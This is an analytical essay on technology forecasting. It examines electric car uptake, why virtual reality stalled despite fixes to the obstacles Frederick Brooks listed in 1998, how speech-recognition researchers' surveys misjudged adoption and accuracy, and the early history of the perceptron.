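Electric cars have spread at very different speeds across countries, even though batteries trade on a world market. In 2025 they made up 97 percent of new car sales in Norway, almost 55 percent in China, about 10 percent in the United States and less than 3 percent in Japan. Battery prices explain some of the difference. They are lowest in China, where electric cars already cost about the same as petrol cars in almost every segment. In Europe and North America, electric cars still cost more.

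Government policy and local conditions explain much of the rest. Norway exempted battery cars from its purchase tax, so they could compete long before packs reached $100. After federal tax credits ended in September 2025, American electric car sales in the last quarter were 45 percent lower than a year earlier. In Japan many people live in apartments without private parking, charging points are scarce, and carmakers have concentrated on hybrids. Petrol prices also matter. In the second quarter of 2026, when war in the Middle East had unsettled fuel prices, electric car sales worldwide were 35 percent higher than in the first quarter, though part of the rise was a rebound from a weak start to the year.

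Electric cars also came into mass use before battery prices reached the threshold. Battery-only cars passed a tenth of world sales around 2023, when the average pack still cost $139 per kilowatt-hour. An analyst in 2010 who had the whole price record since the early 1990s, and knew to rely on it over the last few years of prices, could have told a carmaker to expect affordable batteries in the 2020s. That forecast would have been enough to reject the Electric Power Research Institute's date and to time research on a new model, but not to choose the year to open a factory or the country to build it in.

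## Did virtual reality arrive once its known obstacles fell?

Virtual reality (VR) lets someone look around a computer-generated scene by moving their head, usually in a headset. It is a good test of the bottleneck view because Frederick Brooks listed what VR lacked in 1998, long before anyone knew how it would turn out. Headset makers have since fixed most of the faults on his list. Sales rose until about 2021 and then fell.

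### Three waves in fifty years

In March 1965 the computer scientist Ivan Sutherland told a conference to think of a computer screen as a window onto a virtual world, and challenged his colleagues to make that world look, sound, move and feel real. Brooks, who was in the audience, told Bye in *VR Pioneers Fred Brooks & Henry Fuchs on the History of VR*, a panel discussion recorded in 2018, that one sentence of the talk changed his life. By 1968 Sutherland had built a headset, so heavy that it hung from the ceiling, that made glowing lines appear in the room around the wearer.

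Companies began selling VR in the 1980s, and EFF's *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace* describes visits to two of them. VPL Research sold a headset and a glove that tracked the wearer's hand. Its chief executive, Jaron Lanier, called VR "the biggest thing since we landed on the Moon", though VPL's full systems cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Autodesk, a maker of drafting software, set out in September 1988 to offer VR within 16 months to anyone with $15,000 and a desktop computer. By November 1989, only one programmer was still working on the project full time.

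Most American government funding for VR disappeared in about 1996, according to Zyda's *Why the VR You See Now Is Not the Real VR*, and the field went quiet for a decade and a half. Then a start-up called Oculus crowdfunded a headset that cost about a tenth as much as earlier ones. Facebook, now Meta, bought Oculus for $2 billion in 2014. Oculus, HTC and Sony all released consumer headsets in 2016.

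VR arrived in 1968 if arrival means a first demonstration, and in the 1980s if it means a first product on sale. Its price became competitive around 2020, when Facebook launched the Quest 2 at $299, about the price of a games console. The Quest 2 needed no separate computer, but VR has still not reached mass use.

### The obstacles Brooks listed

In *Is There Any Real Virtue In Virtual Reality?*, a talk at the University of North Carolina, Brooks (1998) listed eight faults on a slide headed "It Almost Works". Three years earlier, a committee of American researchers had reached similar conclusions in the National Research Council's *Virtual Reality* (1995), written to advise government agencies on what to fund. Neither gave a date for fixing the faults. Brooks wrote only that "The technologies will get there", so the list has to be judged by when each fault went away.

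The levels in the table come from Brooks and the committee where they gave one. The headset figures are mostly the makers' own specifications.

| Fault | Level needed | When a consumer headset reached it | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag between head movement and image | 15 to 25 milliseconds | 2016, at about 20 | Some software still makes people sick |
| Poor resolution | 60 pixels per degree, to match good eyesight | Not yet in a mass-market headset: about 12 in 2016, 25 in 2023 | More than a twofold improvement |
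| Narrow field of view | Over 100 degrees across counts as large | 2016, roughly | People see about 200 degrees |
| Simple scenes | More than 1 million polygons, drawn in real time | 2016, with a powerful PC | Headsets without a PC draw less detail |
| Virtual objects out of line with real ones | No figure given | About 2023, using cameras that film the room | Video looks worse than the real room |
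| Bad ergonomics | Comfortable for long periods | Not clearly reached | Headsets still weigh about half a kilogram |
| Cables that limit movement | Free movement around a room | 2019, with the first Oculus Quest | Batteries last two or three hours |
| Tedious model building | No figure given | Partly, by 2016, thanks to game-making software | Good VR software is still expensive to make |

Brooks's remark that users were "legally blind" was close to literally true. According to Zyda, a typical 1995 headset had 320 pixels across for each eye. Over a 60-degree field of view, that is about five pixels per degree, slightly fewer than the six or so that someone at the American threshold for legal blindness can make out.

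Like other bottleneck forecasts, the table includes an obstacle with no measurable threshold. Headsets met Brooks's thresholds for lag and scene complexity by 2016, but his list had none for ergonomics, so people can still blame slow sales on unsolved ergonomics.

If headset resolution keeps growing as fast as it did from 2016 to 2023, it will reach 60 pixels per degree in about 2032. At the slower average rate since 1995, it will get there in about 2038. As with batteries, the date depends on the period chosen, and the resolution data has only three points. The threshold is also doubtful, because the committee thought that a display often doesn't need to show everything the eye can take in.

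The committee correctly expected the commercial market to supply the computing hardware without government help, which happened largely because people bought graphics chips to play games. It also reported that an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought he could already build a prototype display with 2,000 by 2,000 pixels. Mass-market headsets reached about that resolution between 2020 and 2023, so such a display was feasible a quarter of a century before it was cheap enough for them to use.

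The committee also listed needs that Brooks left off his slide. Two of its four equipment priorities were devices that let users feel objects and devices that let them walk through a virtual world. Consumer headsets still do little of either, and their controllers mostly vibrate.

### What market analysts expected

In 2016 an analyst going through Brooks's list of obstacles could have marked lag, field of view and scene complexity as solved, and could have seen that cables would soon be unnecessary. Several firms published forecasts that year, most of them for VR combined with augmented reality (AR), which overlays virtual images on the real world.

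In its base case, Goldman Sachs expected 125 million headsets a year by 2025. The research firm IDC (2016) forecast 64.8 million VR devices and 45.6 million AR devices for 2020. In August 2016, it forecast more than $162 billion in AR and VR revenue for 2020 (Next TV, *Global AR/VR Revenues To Eclipse $162B in 2020*). The consultancy Digi-Capital expected $120 billion for 2020, including $30 billion from VR (Advanced Television, *VR revenue could be $120bn by 2020*, 2016).

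| Forecast | Made | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC | April 2016 | 110 million devices in 2020 | A peak of 11.2 million in 2021 |
| Goldman Sachs, base case | January 2016 | 125 million headsets in 2025 | About 5.5 million standalone headsets in 2025 |
| Goldman Sachs, slowest case | January 2016 | $15 billion of hardware in 2025 | About $4 billion expected in 2026 |
| IDC | 2025 | More than 11.2 million headsets in 2026 | About 6 million, on IDC's mid-2026 forecast |

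The comparisons are loose because the firms counted different devices. For example, IDC's 2016 total included plastic holders that turned a phone into a headset, and the 5.5 million figure excludes headsets that plug into a console or PC. But differences in counting cannot explain a tenfold or twentyfold gap.

Goldman's forecasts for hardware sales ranged from $15 billion in its slowest case to $110 billion, and actual sales fell below even the low figure. IDC's latest forecasts imply about $4 billion in 2026 from headsets and from glasses with displays. Adding smart glasses without displays, which play sound and take pictures, raises the total to about $9 billion.

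The fourth row covers a forecast only one year ahead. In 2025 IDC expected shipments to grow 87 percent in 2026 and pass the 2021 peak, according to TelecomLead's *AR/VR headset market faces 2025 decline before strong rebound in 2026*. By June 2026 IDC expected 3.2 million mixed-reality headsets, which can also show the wearer's surroundings, and 3 million display glasses (IDC's *Smart Glasses Surge* (2026)). For 2030 it expects 22.6 million of the two combined, a fifth of what it once forecast for 2020. If the 2030 forecast is right, IDC's 2016 forecast will have a timing error of more than ten years.

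The forecasters seem to have treated launch dates as the main uncertainty. Digi-Capital cut its 2020 market forecast from $150 billion to $120 billion because consumer AR looked likely to launch in 2017 instead of 2016, its founder told UploadVR (*Analyst Shaves $30 Billion Off Mixed Reality Market Projection for 2020*, 2016). This reasoning assumes that people would buy the products about as soon as they launched. Goldman's analysts allowed for slower growth than that of smartphones or tablets, but they compared headsets only with products that had succeeded, the same mistake that inflated the 1970 projection of video calling made for NASA.

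Deloitte (2016) made a more cautious forecast. It predicted that VR would have its first billion-dollar year, but noted that earlier devices worn on the face, such as 3D television glasses, had not sold to a mass market. It suggested that most people might not want to change their behaviour in the way VR required.

### The decline since 2021

Sales of standalone headsets peaked in 2021 and 2022, when the pandemic kept people at home. Omdia, another research firm, expects them to fall 15 percent to 4.7 million in 2026 and to fall again in 2027, the fifth year of decline in a row. Omdia's figures for the first half of 2026, reported in Telecompaper's *Global XR headwear shipments fall 39% in H1 on headset slump*, imply sales of about 1.4 million headsets of all kinds, half as many as a year earlier. Even the 2026 forecast may therefore be too optimistic, since makers would have to sell at least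 3.3 million in the second half, which includes the Christmas season, to meet it.

Other firms report smaller falls. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR (AR & VR Headsets) Market Share* (2026) puts the drop in VR shipments at 18 percent in the second quarter. IDC's *Augmented and Virtual Reality Headsets Market Insights* (2026) reports mixed-reality headsets down 22 percent and other VR headsets down 38 percent from the same quarter of 2025. Part of the fall has little to do with VR itself. Meta raised the price of its Quest headsets in April because memory chips had become more expensive, and American buyers were also facing higher inflation. But Quest shipments had already dropped 42 percent in 2025. Ubrani and Llamas's *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category* (2026) attributes that drop to supply problems and to weakening demand from everyone except keen gamers.

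Meta has spent more on VR than any other company. It reported that Reality Labs, the division that makes its headsets and glasses, lost $19.2 billion in 2025, up from $17.7 billion in 2024. The 2025 loss is eight times what IDC expects all makers to earn from mixed-reality headsets in 2026, though the loss also covers smart glasses and long-term research. In January 2026 Meta cut about a tenth of the division's jobs, roughly 1,500, and closed several of its VR game studios, saying it was moving investment toward wearables such as glasses.

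Advanced Television's *VR market under pressure as AI smart glasses take-off* (2026) quotes an Omdia analyst who said that Meta, Apple, Samsung and Huawei had all delayed or scaled back headsets in favour of lightweight glasses. In the second quarter of 2026, display glasses made up 48 percent of the devices that IDC counts as AR and VR headsets, up from 29 percent a year earlier. Most of these glasses work as a portable screen for a phone or games console and don't create a virtual world like Sutherland's.

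### An obstacle that remains

One explanation is that an obstacle remains, and discomfort, which was on both lists, is the obvious candidate. The committee warned that unless comfort improved radically, people would use VR only in emergencies or for very short periods. Its news release, reproduced in the National Academy of Sciences' *Substantial Technology Gap Exists Between What Is Virtual, What Is Reality* (1994), reported that people who wore headsets for a long time often suffered fatigue, drowsiness, irritability or nausea.

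The committee also explained that developers might underrate the problem because most people had tried VR only in short demonstrations, where comfort hardly matters. Brooks had seen the effect of longer use in 1992, when he and his wife used a headset to walk through a model of their planned kitchen. They found that two hanging cabinets spoiled the room, but after about 15 minutes she asked him to get her out because the lag was making her sick.

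Lag has improved greatly since then, but weight has not. The Oculus Rift of 2016 weighed about 470 grams, and the Quest 3 of 2023 weighs about 515. Smart glasses are much lighter and have sold fast. Makers shipped 2.7 million pairs without displays in 2024, and IDC expects 13.6 million in 2026. Deloitte's doubt about devices worn on the face looks too broad, since people buy them when they are light and look ordinary. These sales fit the comfort explanation only loosely, because people buy the glasses for music, photographs and an AI assistant rather than virtual reality.

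The other possible explanation is a shortage of content, which neither list covered properly. Brooks complained that virtual worlds were tedious to build, which is a problem of tools, but he did not list the need for thousands of games and programs good enough to bring people back every week. Zyda, writing as the 2016 headsets went on sale, thought the biggest issue was how to tell stories in VR as engaging as films or ordinary games. Studios make VR games and programs only if enough people own headsets, and people buy headsets only if there is enough to do with them. Meta's studio closures will make it harder to supply enough content, so falling sales could lead to further declines, whatever buyers originally wanted.

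### A direction that may be wrong

The other explanation is that most people do not want VR enough to use it regularly, however good the headset. The timing of the decline supports this. The Quest 3 was sharper than the Quest 2 and showed the wearer's surroundings in colour, so it should have sold better if technical faults had been holding buyers back. It also cost $200 more at launch, which makes the comparison less clear. But in late 2024 Meta released the Quest 3S, with a faster chip and colour cameras, at the Quest 2's old price of $299, and shipments still fell the next year.

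Brooks himself had raised the possibility. In his 1998 talk, he asked whether researchers could make virtual worlds good enough and, "If so, so what?" He wrote that there was "limited proof so far" that a headset was better than a large 3D screen, and he did not count a headset as essential to VR. Anyone who took only the eight faults from his talk would have missed the second question, which was more important.

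Brooks's answer depended on the use. He thought the best VR was still the flight simulator, and recalled one at British Airways that cost $13 million. The committee picked out four promising fields: training, medicine, hazardous work, and design and manufacturing, including marketing. In 2026 Counterpoint Research found that demand from companies and governments was holding up better than demand from consumers. VR has arrived for some professional uses, and the forecasts were right about the direction there. The forecasts of 2016 depended on most households wanting VR, which is still unproven.

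Henry Fuchs, who worked on VR with Brooks at North Carolina, drew this distinction in the 2018 discussion. He said that companies in the 1990s had wanted to sell to surgeons and helicopter designers, but "now they want to make sales to everybody." He worried that things would be worse in three to five years, and guessed that VR would come in about ten years. Omdia's run of annual declines began in 2023, five years later. Fuchs had considered who would have to buy the headsets to repay the billions invested in them, without using a cost curve or a list of missing parts.

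VR could still follow the videophone, which looked like a failure until video calling became a feature of other devices. Ubrani and Llamas expect display glasses to take over experiences that now need a headset. If they do, people will probably say that the forecasters of 2016 were right about the direction but wrong about the date, and VR will become another example of such a forecast selected in hindsight.

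### How to tell the two apart

Both explanations predict weak sales, so sales figures can't distinguish between them. Usage records would help more, and Meta must have them for millions of headset owners. If discomfort drives people away, their sessions should be short from the start, even in games they like. If they lack a reason to return, their sessions should be of normal length but become less frequent as the novelty wears off, and usage should recover for as long as a popular new game holds their interest.

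A cleaner test would be to lend people headsets that run the same software and differ only in weight, then count how many in each group still use them after six months. A large gap would suggest that comfort was the obstacle. If both groups stopped at the same rate, the problem would be a lack of either content or demand, and a second experiment that varied the choice of games and programs could help show which.

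Anyone who thinks an obstacle remains could also commit to a test in advance, for example by predicting that a headset weighing under 200 grams, with 60 pixels per degree and a price below $500, will outsell the Quest 2 within three years of its launch. If the headset did not, they would have to give up the explanation or name another obstacle. Judging by the resolution trend alone, such a mass-market headset is unlikely before the early 2030s.

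## Did speech researchers see their own date coming?

Market analysts made most of the dated forecasts for virtual reality, while speech recognition researchers predicted dates for their own field's progress. The researchers answered the same questions five times between 1997 and 2021. They expected people to use the technology sooner than people did, but for most of that period they expected machines to match human accuracy much later than machines did, at least on one well-known test.

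### Five surveys of one field

Roger Moore, a British speech researcher, ran the first survey at a workshop in December 1997. He gave the attendees twelve statements, including one that television captioning would be automatic and pervasive, and asked them to write the year each would come true, or an X for never. *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* (Moore, 2005) reports that 81 of the 180 attendees replied. He repeated the survey every six years, later with Ricard Marxer, always keeping the original twelve statements. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives the combined results.

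| Survey | Respondents | Median year, twelve statements | Years ahead | "Never" | Median year for matching an average human transcriber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | 2020 |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 2030 |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 2035 |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | 2030 |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 2030 |

Medians summarize these answers better than averages do, because a few people in 1997 wrote dates such as 5001, which pulled that year's average to 2056. The 2021 figures are the least reliable, since only 21 people replied and they may have been the most enthusiastic.

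The attendees in 1997 found the results so discouraging that they agreed not to publish them, in case funding agencies saw them. Moore published them eight years later. If other fields also withhold their more pessimistic forecasts, the published ones will be more optimistic than the researchers were.

### Why the future got no nearer

Between the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the overall median predicted date moved ten years later, although only six years had passed. In both surveys, the most common answers were about ten years ahead. One 1997 respondent answered every question with "in 10 years" and added that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. After the third survey, Moore (2011) concluded in *Progress and prospects for speech technology* that the future was "generally no nearer" than before.

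Moore's explanation is partly psychological. He saw strong evidence that people expect most hard problems to be solved a fixed number of years in the future and that they prefer round numbers. The researchers also had little good news to respond to. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a timeline of the field on Moore's website, records a consensus at a major conference in September 2003 that progress from existing methods was slowing and speech companies were running out of money.

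The test results had stalled too. Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. A standard test is Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls between strangers discussing a given topic. *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the error rate on Switchboard levelled off at around 15 percent in the mid-2000s.

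If a technology is waiting for a single idea, as in the sceptics' model, it is reasonable for the expected date to move back one year every year. But the overall median moved back 18 years in the 12 years to 2009, so the respondents were also becoming more pessimistic. That can be reasonable too, because each year without the idea is a reason to think it is harder to find than expected. The respondents could not tell from their own lack of progress whether the idea was about to arrive.

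### Too early about use, too late about accuracy

In 1997 the median respondent expected more than half of new PCs to come with dictation software by 2000, most automated telephone lines to accept speech by 2002, and voice recognition to be common in homes by 2007. The 2021 respondents dated the same three events to 2020, 2021 and 2022. If they were right, the 1997 forecasts were 20, 19 and 15 years too early.

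The PC figure is doubtful, though. Windows came on most new PCs and included speech recognition from January 2007, so the statement arguably came true then, and the error was about +7. Yet the median respondent in 2009 put the date at 2015. Perhaps respondents were thinking of people using dictation, although the statement was only about whether PCs had it. In the 1997 discussion, many were sure that dictation would be available on most PCs, but they disagreed about how many people would choose to use it.

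People's preferences mattered in other cases too. The median date for booking airline tickets by voice moved from 2007 in the first survey to 2032 in the fourth, when 41 percent answered "never". In an earlier paper with the same main title, Moore and Marxer (2016) report that respondents thought booking on websites was easier. As with virtual reality, a list of technical obstacles would have missed this preference.

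The forecasts of accuracy erred in the opposite direction. The median date for matching an average human transcriber was 2020 in the first survey and 2035 in the third. In August 2017, Microsoft reported that its system had matched professional transcribers on Switchboard. Measured against that result, the forecasts in the first four surveys were 3, 13, 18 and 13 years too late. The third survey, in 2009, forecast a wait of 26 years, but the actual wait was eight.

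Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, repeats the common saying that short-term forecasts are too optimistic and long-term ones too pessimistic, and gives the usual explanation that people extrapolate linearly while progress is exponential. The surveys fit the saying better than they fit the explanation. The researchers of 2009 had seen error rates level off, so extending the recent trend exponentially would not have helped.

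By the fourth survey, in December 2015, a trend was visible. The best error rates on Switchboard were 8.0 percent in 2015 and 6.6 percent in 2016. A forecaster who expected the same fall again would have predicted 5.2 percent for 2017, close to the 5.1 percent that Microsoft reported. Two data points are weak evidence of a trend, but Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, gave a similar date in January 2016, when he said that speech recognition would reach parity with humans within three years. His own group built the system, so he could help make his forecast come true.

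The 2015 respondents may have had a harder standard in mind than a single test. In 2021, four years after Microsoft's result, the median forecast for matching an average transcriber was still 2030, so most respondents evidently did not think it had happened. If it does happen in 2030, the 1997 forecast will have been ten years too early and the 2009 forecast five years too late, which would make the 2009 forecast too pessimistic by either standard.

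### How neural networks replaced the standard method

From the 1980s, most speech recognition systems used hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM represents speech as a chain of hidden states, roughly the successive parts of each speech sound. It gives the probability that one state follows another and the probability that each state produces a given short piece of sound. The software searches for the words most likely to have produced the whole recording. A separate language model, usually based on how often short runs of words occur in text, helps it choose between words that sound alike.

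Fred Jelinek, one of the pioneers of HMMs, wrote in 1996 that researchers should keep looking for something better, but that HMMs were probably "like the wheel, the building crane or silicon". In a 2003 survey, 41 percent of respondents said that most systems would never completely abandon HMMs, and the median date for abandoning them was 2040. For language models based on short runs of words, 47 percent said that most systems would never completely abandon them.

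Few people expected the replacement to be neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. According to Moore's timeline, Dennis Klatt, a leading speech scientist, told Moore in 1987 that neural networks would not lead to anything. Three other researchers warned in 1996 that pursuing only the methods that lowered the error rate "often leads to the suppression of innovation". A new method usually starts out worse than one refined for twenty years, so a field that judges every idea by its current error rate will tend to drop new ones.

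In the 2009 survey, 29 percent of respondents still said HMMs would never fall out of use. In August 2011, Microsoft researchers reported that deep (many-layered) neural networks had cut errors on Switchboard by a third compared with traditional methods. Hannun attributes the gains that followed to larger sets of transcribed speech, faster graphics chips and better training methods. Respondents' optimism in 2009 did not depend on how long they had worked in speech recognition, so experience apparently did not help them see the change coming.

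Neural networks replaced HMMs in stages. According to *Deep Learning for Distant Speech Recognition* (2017), from 2012 researchers used the networks for one job inside the older systems, estimating how well each slice of sound matched each HMM state. The HMM still linked the states into words. As late as 2017, IBM's own attempt at human accuracy used a network with 32,000 outputs, one for each HMM state. Researchers then built single networks that turn sound directly into text without an HMM.

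*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the open-source systems on a public ranking by design, as of March 2026. All the systems are neural networks, and none of the categories is an HMM. The medians from 2015 and 2021 both put the end of HMMs at 2025, which looks about right. Measured against that date, the 2003 median was about 15 years too late, and the 41 percent were wrong altogether.

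### What the 2017 result covered

Microsoft had first announced parity a year earlier. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) reported error rates on Switchboard of 5.8 percent for their system and 5.9 percent for professional transcribers. They had sent the recordings through Microsoft's usual transcription contractor without telling the transcribers about the experiment. A later version has a more cautious title, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, and describes the human figure as the error rate of commercial bulk transcription.

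IBM's researchers thought 5.9 percent was too high. For *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), they had three people transcribe the same calls and a fourth check their work. After checking, the best of the three had an error rate of 5.1 percent, compared with 5.5 percent for IBM's system. Microsoft then improved its own system to 5.1 percent. The threshold had moved because people make fewer errors when they take more care. But the survey had asked about an average individual transcriber, and IBM's three averaged 5.7 percent before the checks, so by that standard machines had passed the threshold on Switchboard.

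But this test was small and unusually easy. It contains about two hours of speech by 40 people, 36 of whom also appear in the recordings used for training. Saon and colleagues at IBM noted that their models were very good at memorising the speech patterns of speakers in the training data. On CallHome, a set of calls between friends and relatives, IBM's system had an error rate of 10.3 percent, compared with 6.8 percent for the best human transcriber. Saon and colleagues called parity there "a distant dream".

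In its 2017 announcement, Microsoft listed other conditions in which machines still did worse than people: noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents, and speaking styles or languages with little training data. It added that computers had much further to go in understanding what the words meant. Hannun wrote in 2021 that people still understood speech better than machines in most settings, although machines had beaten human error rates on the two most popular tests.

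In March 2026 the best system on the open leaderboard had an average error of 5.42 percent on short English clips, about one word in 18. On longer recordings the best figure was 7.32 percent. These figures show no clear improvement on 2017, but they come from far more varied recordings, including meetings, company earnings calls, speeches and audiobooks, and several of the sets contain spontaneous speech. The leaderboard ranks only machines, so it doesn't show whether they match an average transcriber on this material. Machines are clearly faster, however. The system that leads on short clips can process an hour of speech in about seven seconds on one graphics chip, while IBM's transcribers needed 12 to 14 hours.

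### How much speech a machine would need

Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, also asked how many hours of training speech a machine would need to match a human listener. He used another group's results for transcribing news broadcasts, in which the error rate fell by a roughly constant number of percentage points each time the training speech grew tenfold. In one series it fell from 26.4 percent with 8 hours to 21.0 percent with 140 hours, about 4.3 points per tenfold increase.

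Extending such lines to almost no errors suggested that a machine would need between 600,000 and 10 million hours of speech, or between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. Moore estimated that a ten-year-old, who already recognises speech well, has heard about 10,000 hours. His earlier calculation in *There's No Data Like More Data* (2001) had also reached 10 million hours. He concluded that adding data was not enough, and that the field needed a method that would make the line steeper.

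Microsoft's 2017 system learned its speech sounds from about 2,000 hours of recordings. On the line above, that much speech would give an error rate of 16 percent, and reaching 5.1 percent would take about 640,000 hours. The system needed some 300 times less speech than the old trend implied. The comparison is rough, because telephone conversation is harder to transcribe than news, while the system had already been trained on most of the test voices. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain without a better method, which Moore had said was missing.

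A large collection of speech apparently helped little without such a method. In 2009 SpinVox, a company that turned voicemail into text, said its system had drawn on 72 years of audio, or about 630,000 hours, which is within Moore's range. A BBC investigation the same month suggested that call-centre staff were transcribing most of the messages, which the company denied.

An analyst in 2003 could have used Moore's calculation to conclude that the existing method would not match people for a very long time, but not to predict when the better method would arrive, because that depended on a discovery. Moore has also tracked progress by how much background noise would reduce a person's accuracy to the machine's. By that measure, machines improved by 0.7 decibels a year on a new task but by only 0.2 a year overall. A gap of 10 decibels would take 14 years to close at the faster rate and 50 years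 at the slower one, so this measure also left the date uncertain by decades.

### Sceptics, sponsors and enthusiasts

J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs, the best-known sceptic, gave no date. In 1969 he complained about a "scarcity in the field of people who behave like scientists". He argued that people recognise speech because they have a general sense of what a conversation is about and can guess what someone has said. If so, machines would have to understand conversation before they could transcribe it. He was partly right. In Microsoft's 2017 system, neural language models that used more of the surrounding words made about a quarter fewer errors than the older kind. But those models learned to guess from text alone, without anything like a person's knowledge of the subject, so transcription did not require full understanding.

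Two years after Pierce's article, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA) began a five-year programme to build machines that understood speech. They were to handle continuous speech with a 1,000-word vocabulary and a restricted grammar, from cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with errors of meaning below 10 percent. One of the programme's systems, Harpy, handled 1,011 words by 1976, according to *Personal LLM Agents* (2024). Klatt, reviewing the programme a year later, was unimpressed that five years and three million dollars had produced nothing better than one student's doctoral project.

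Harpy still met the vocabulary target on time. The programme could set a realistic date because it had defined an easy version of the task and paid people to complete it. But the first dictation software for consumers did not go on sale until 1990, and it required users to pause between words. Software for continuous dictation followed in 1997, 21 years after Harpy.

Ray Kurzweil, whose company had sold dictation software, made bolder forecasts in 1999 and earlier. Moore added several of them to the survey from 2003.

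| Forecast | Kurzweil's date | Researchers' median in 2003 | Researchers' median in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People create most text by continuous speech | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Translating telephones connect people with no common language | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
| Most routine business is with a virtual person | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| People mostly use computers through gesture and conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |

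Kurzweil was too early on all four, but the researchers were not always closer. Microsoft launched Skype Translator, which translates spoken calls, in December 2014. Measured against that first product, Kurzweil was about five years too early and the 2003 respondents about 15 years too late. The 2021 respondents still forecast 2034, so most of them must have had something better or more widespread in mind than Skype Translator.

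Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, also forecast mass use too early. His 2004 forecast that speech would be in every device within ten years was roughly right for phones, but in 2008 he expected that within five years people would make more internet searches by speaking than by typing. In 2015 the median researcher did not expect speech to replace typed searches until 2061, and 44 percent said it never would. Gates could see that the software was improving, but typing remained quick, private and accurate.

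One of the original twelve statements described a telephone call of more than ten minutes in which the caller does not realise that the other speaker is a machine. The median date was 2050 in each of the first three surveys, and about a third of respondents said never. By 2021 the median was 2030 and nobody said never. Hannun remained cautious that year, predicting that voice assistants would improve only incrementally by 2030. He thought speech recognition was now good enough and that understanding language was the remaining bottleneck. He was right about the bottleneck, but chatbots built on large language models removed much of it within about two years.

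## Were neural networks held back by computing power or by ideas?

The neural networks that transformed speech recognition after 2011 descended from a machine that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented to the press in 1958. Journalists were told that its successors would recognise faces and translate speech, which took more than fifty years. Researchers still disagree about whether the delay was due mainly to slow computers or to missing ideas. The answer matters for AI timelines because forecasters can extrapolate the cost of computing but have no comparable trend for new ideas.

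### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each signal it receives by the weight of the connection that carried it, then adds up the results. The simplest kind of unit then outputs 1 if the sum reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when its output is wrong.

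Rosenblatt called his version the perceptron. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 perceptron, which filled a room at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory in Buffalo. It had 400 light sensors, connected at random to 512 intermediate units, which fed eight output units. Small motors turned the dials that stored the weights. When an output unit gave 0 instead of 1, the training rule raised the weight of every active connection to that unit by a fixed amount, and it lowered those weights when the unit gave 1 instead of 0. Rosenblatt proved that if any set of weights worked, this procedure would find one after a finite number of corrections.

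For some simple tasks, no choice of weights gives a single unit the right outputs. Suppose a unit has two inputs and should output 1 only when exactly one of them is on. The threshold must be above zero, or the unit would fire with both inputs off. Each weight must reach the threshold, so that either input alone makes the unit fire. The two weights together then exceed the threshold, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. An extra unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem by firing when both inputs are on and suppressing the output. But the network then has two layers of weights to adjust, and Rosenblatt's learning rule worked for only one.

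### What the two sides forecast

The US Office of Naval Research, which paid for the perceptron, announced it in July 1958. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". A few days later, according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the newspaper ran the headline "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt told reporters that later perceptrons would recognise people and call out their names, and that translating speech from one language to another was only one more step, though a difficult one. Rosenblatt (1958) wrote in his laboratory's magazine that the world was "about to witness the birth" of a machine that could recognise its surroundings without human training.

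None of these forecasts named a year, so nobody can calculate an exact timing error. The difficult step took 56 years if we count to the launch of Skype Translator in 2014.

The demonstration showed how far away these abilities were. A perceptron simulated on a $2 million computer correctly judged whether a square was on the left or right of its field of view in 97 of 100 trials. It compared images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size if both had appeared in random positions. Rosenblatt was open about these limits. In 1962 he published a list of fifteen unsolved problems, including how to train more than one layer of weights, and compared the journalists of 1958 to "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

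Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worked on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as symbols and manipulates them by explicit rules. Their 1969 book *Perceptrons* analysed what a perceptron with one trainable layer could not do, such as judge whether a figure is in one piece. They offered only an "intuitive judgement" that extending perceptrons to more layers was "sterile", and they allowed that someone might still find a good learning rule. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied that people can't see at a glance whether a complicated figure is in one piece either, and that the abilities of larger perceptrons were "mostly unexplored". Block turned out to be right, but neither he nor Minsky and Papert gave a date.

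Forecasts attributed to symbolic AI researchers were also wrong about timing. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it.

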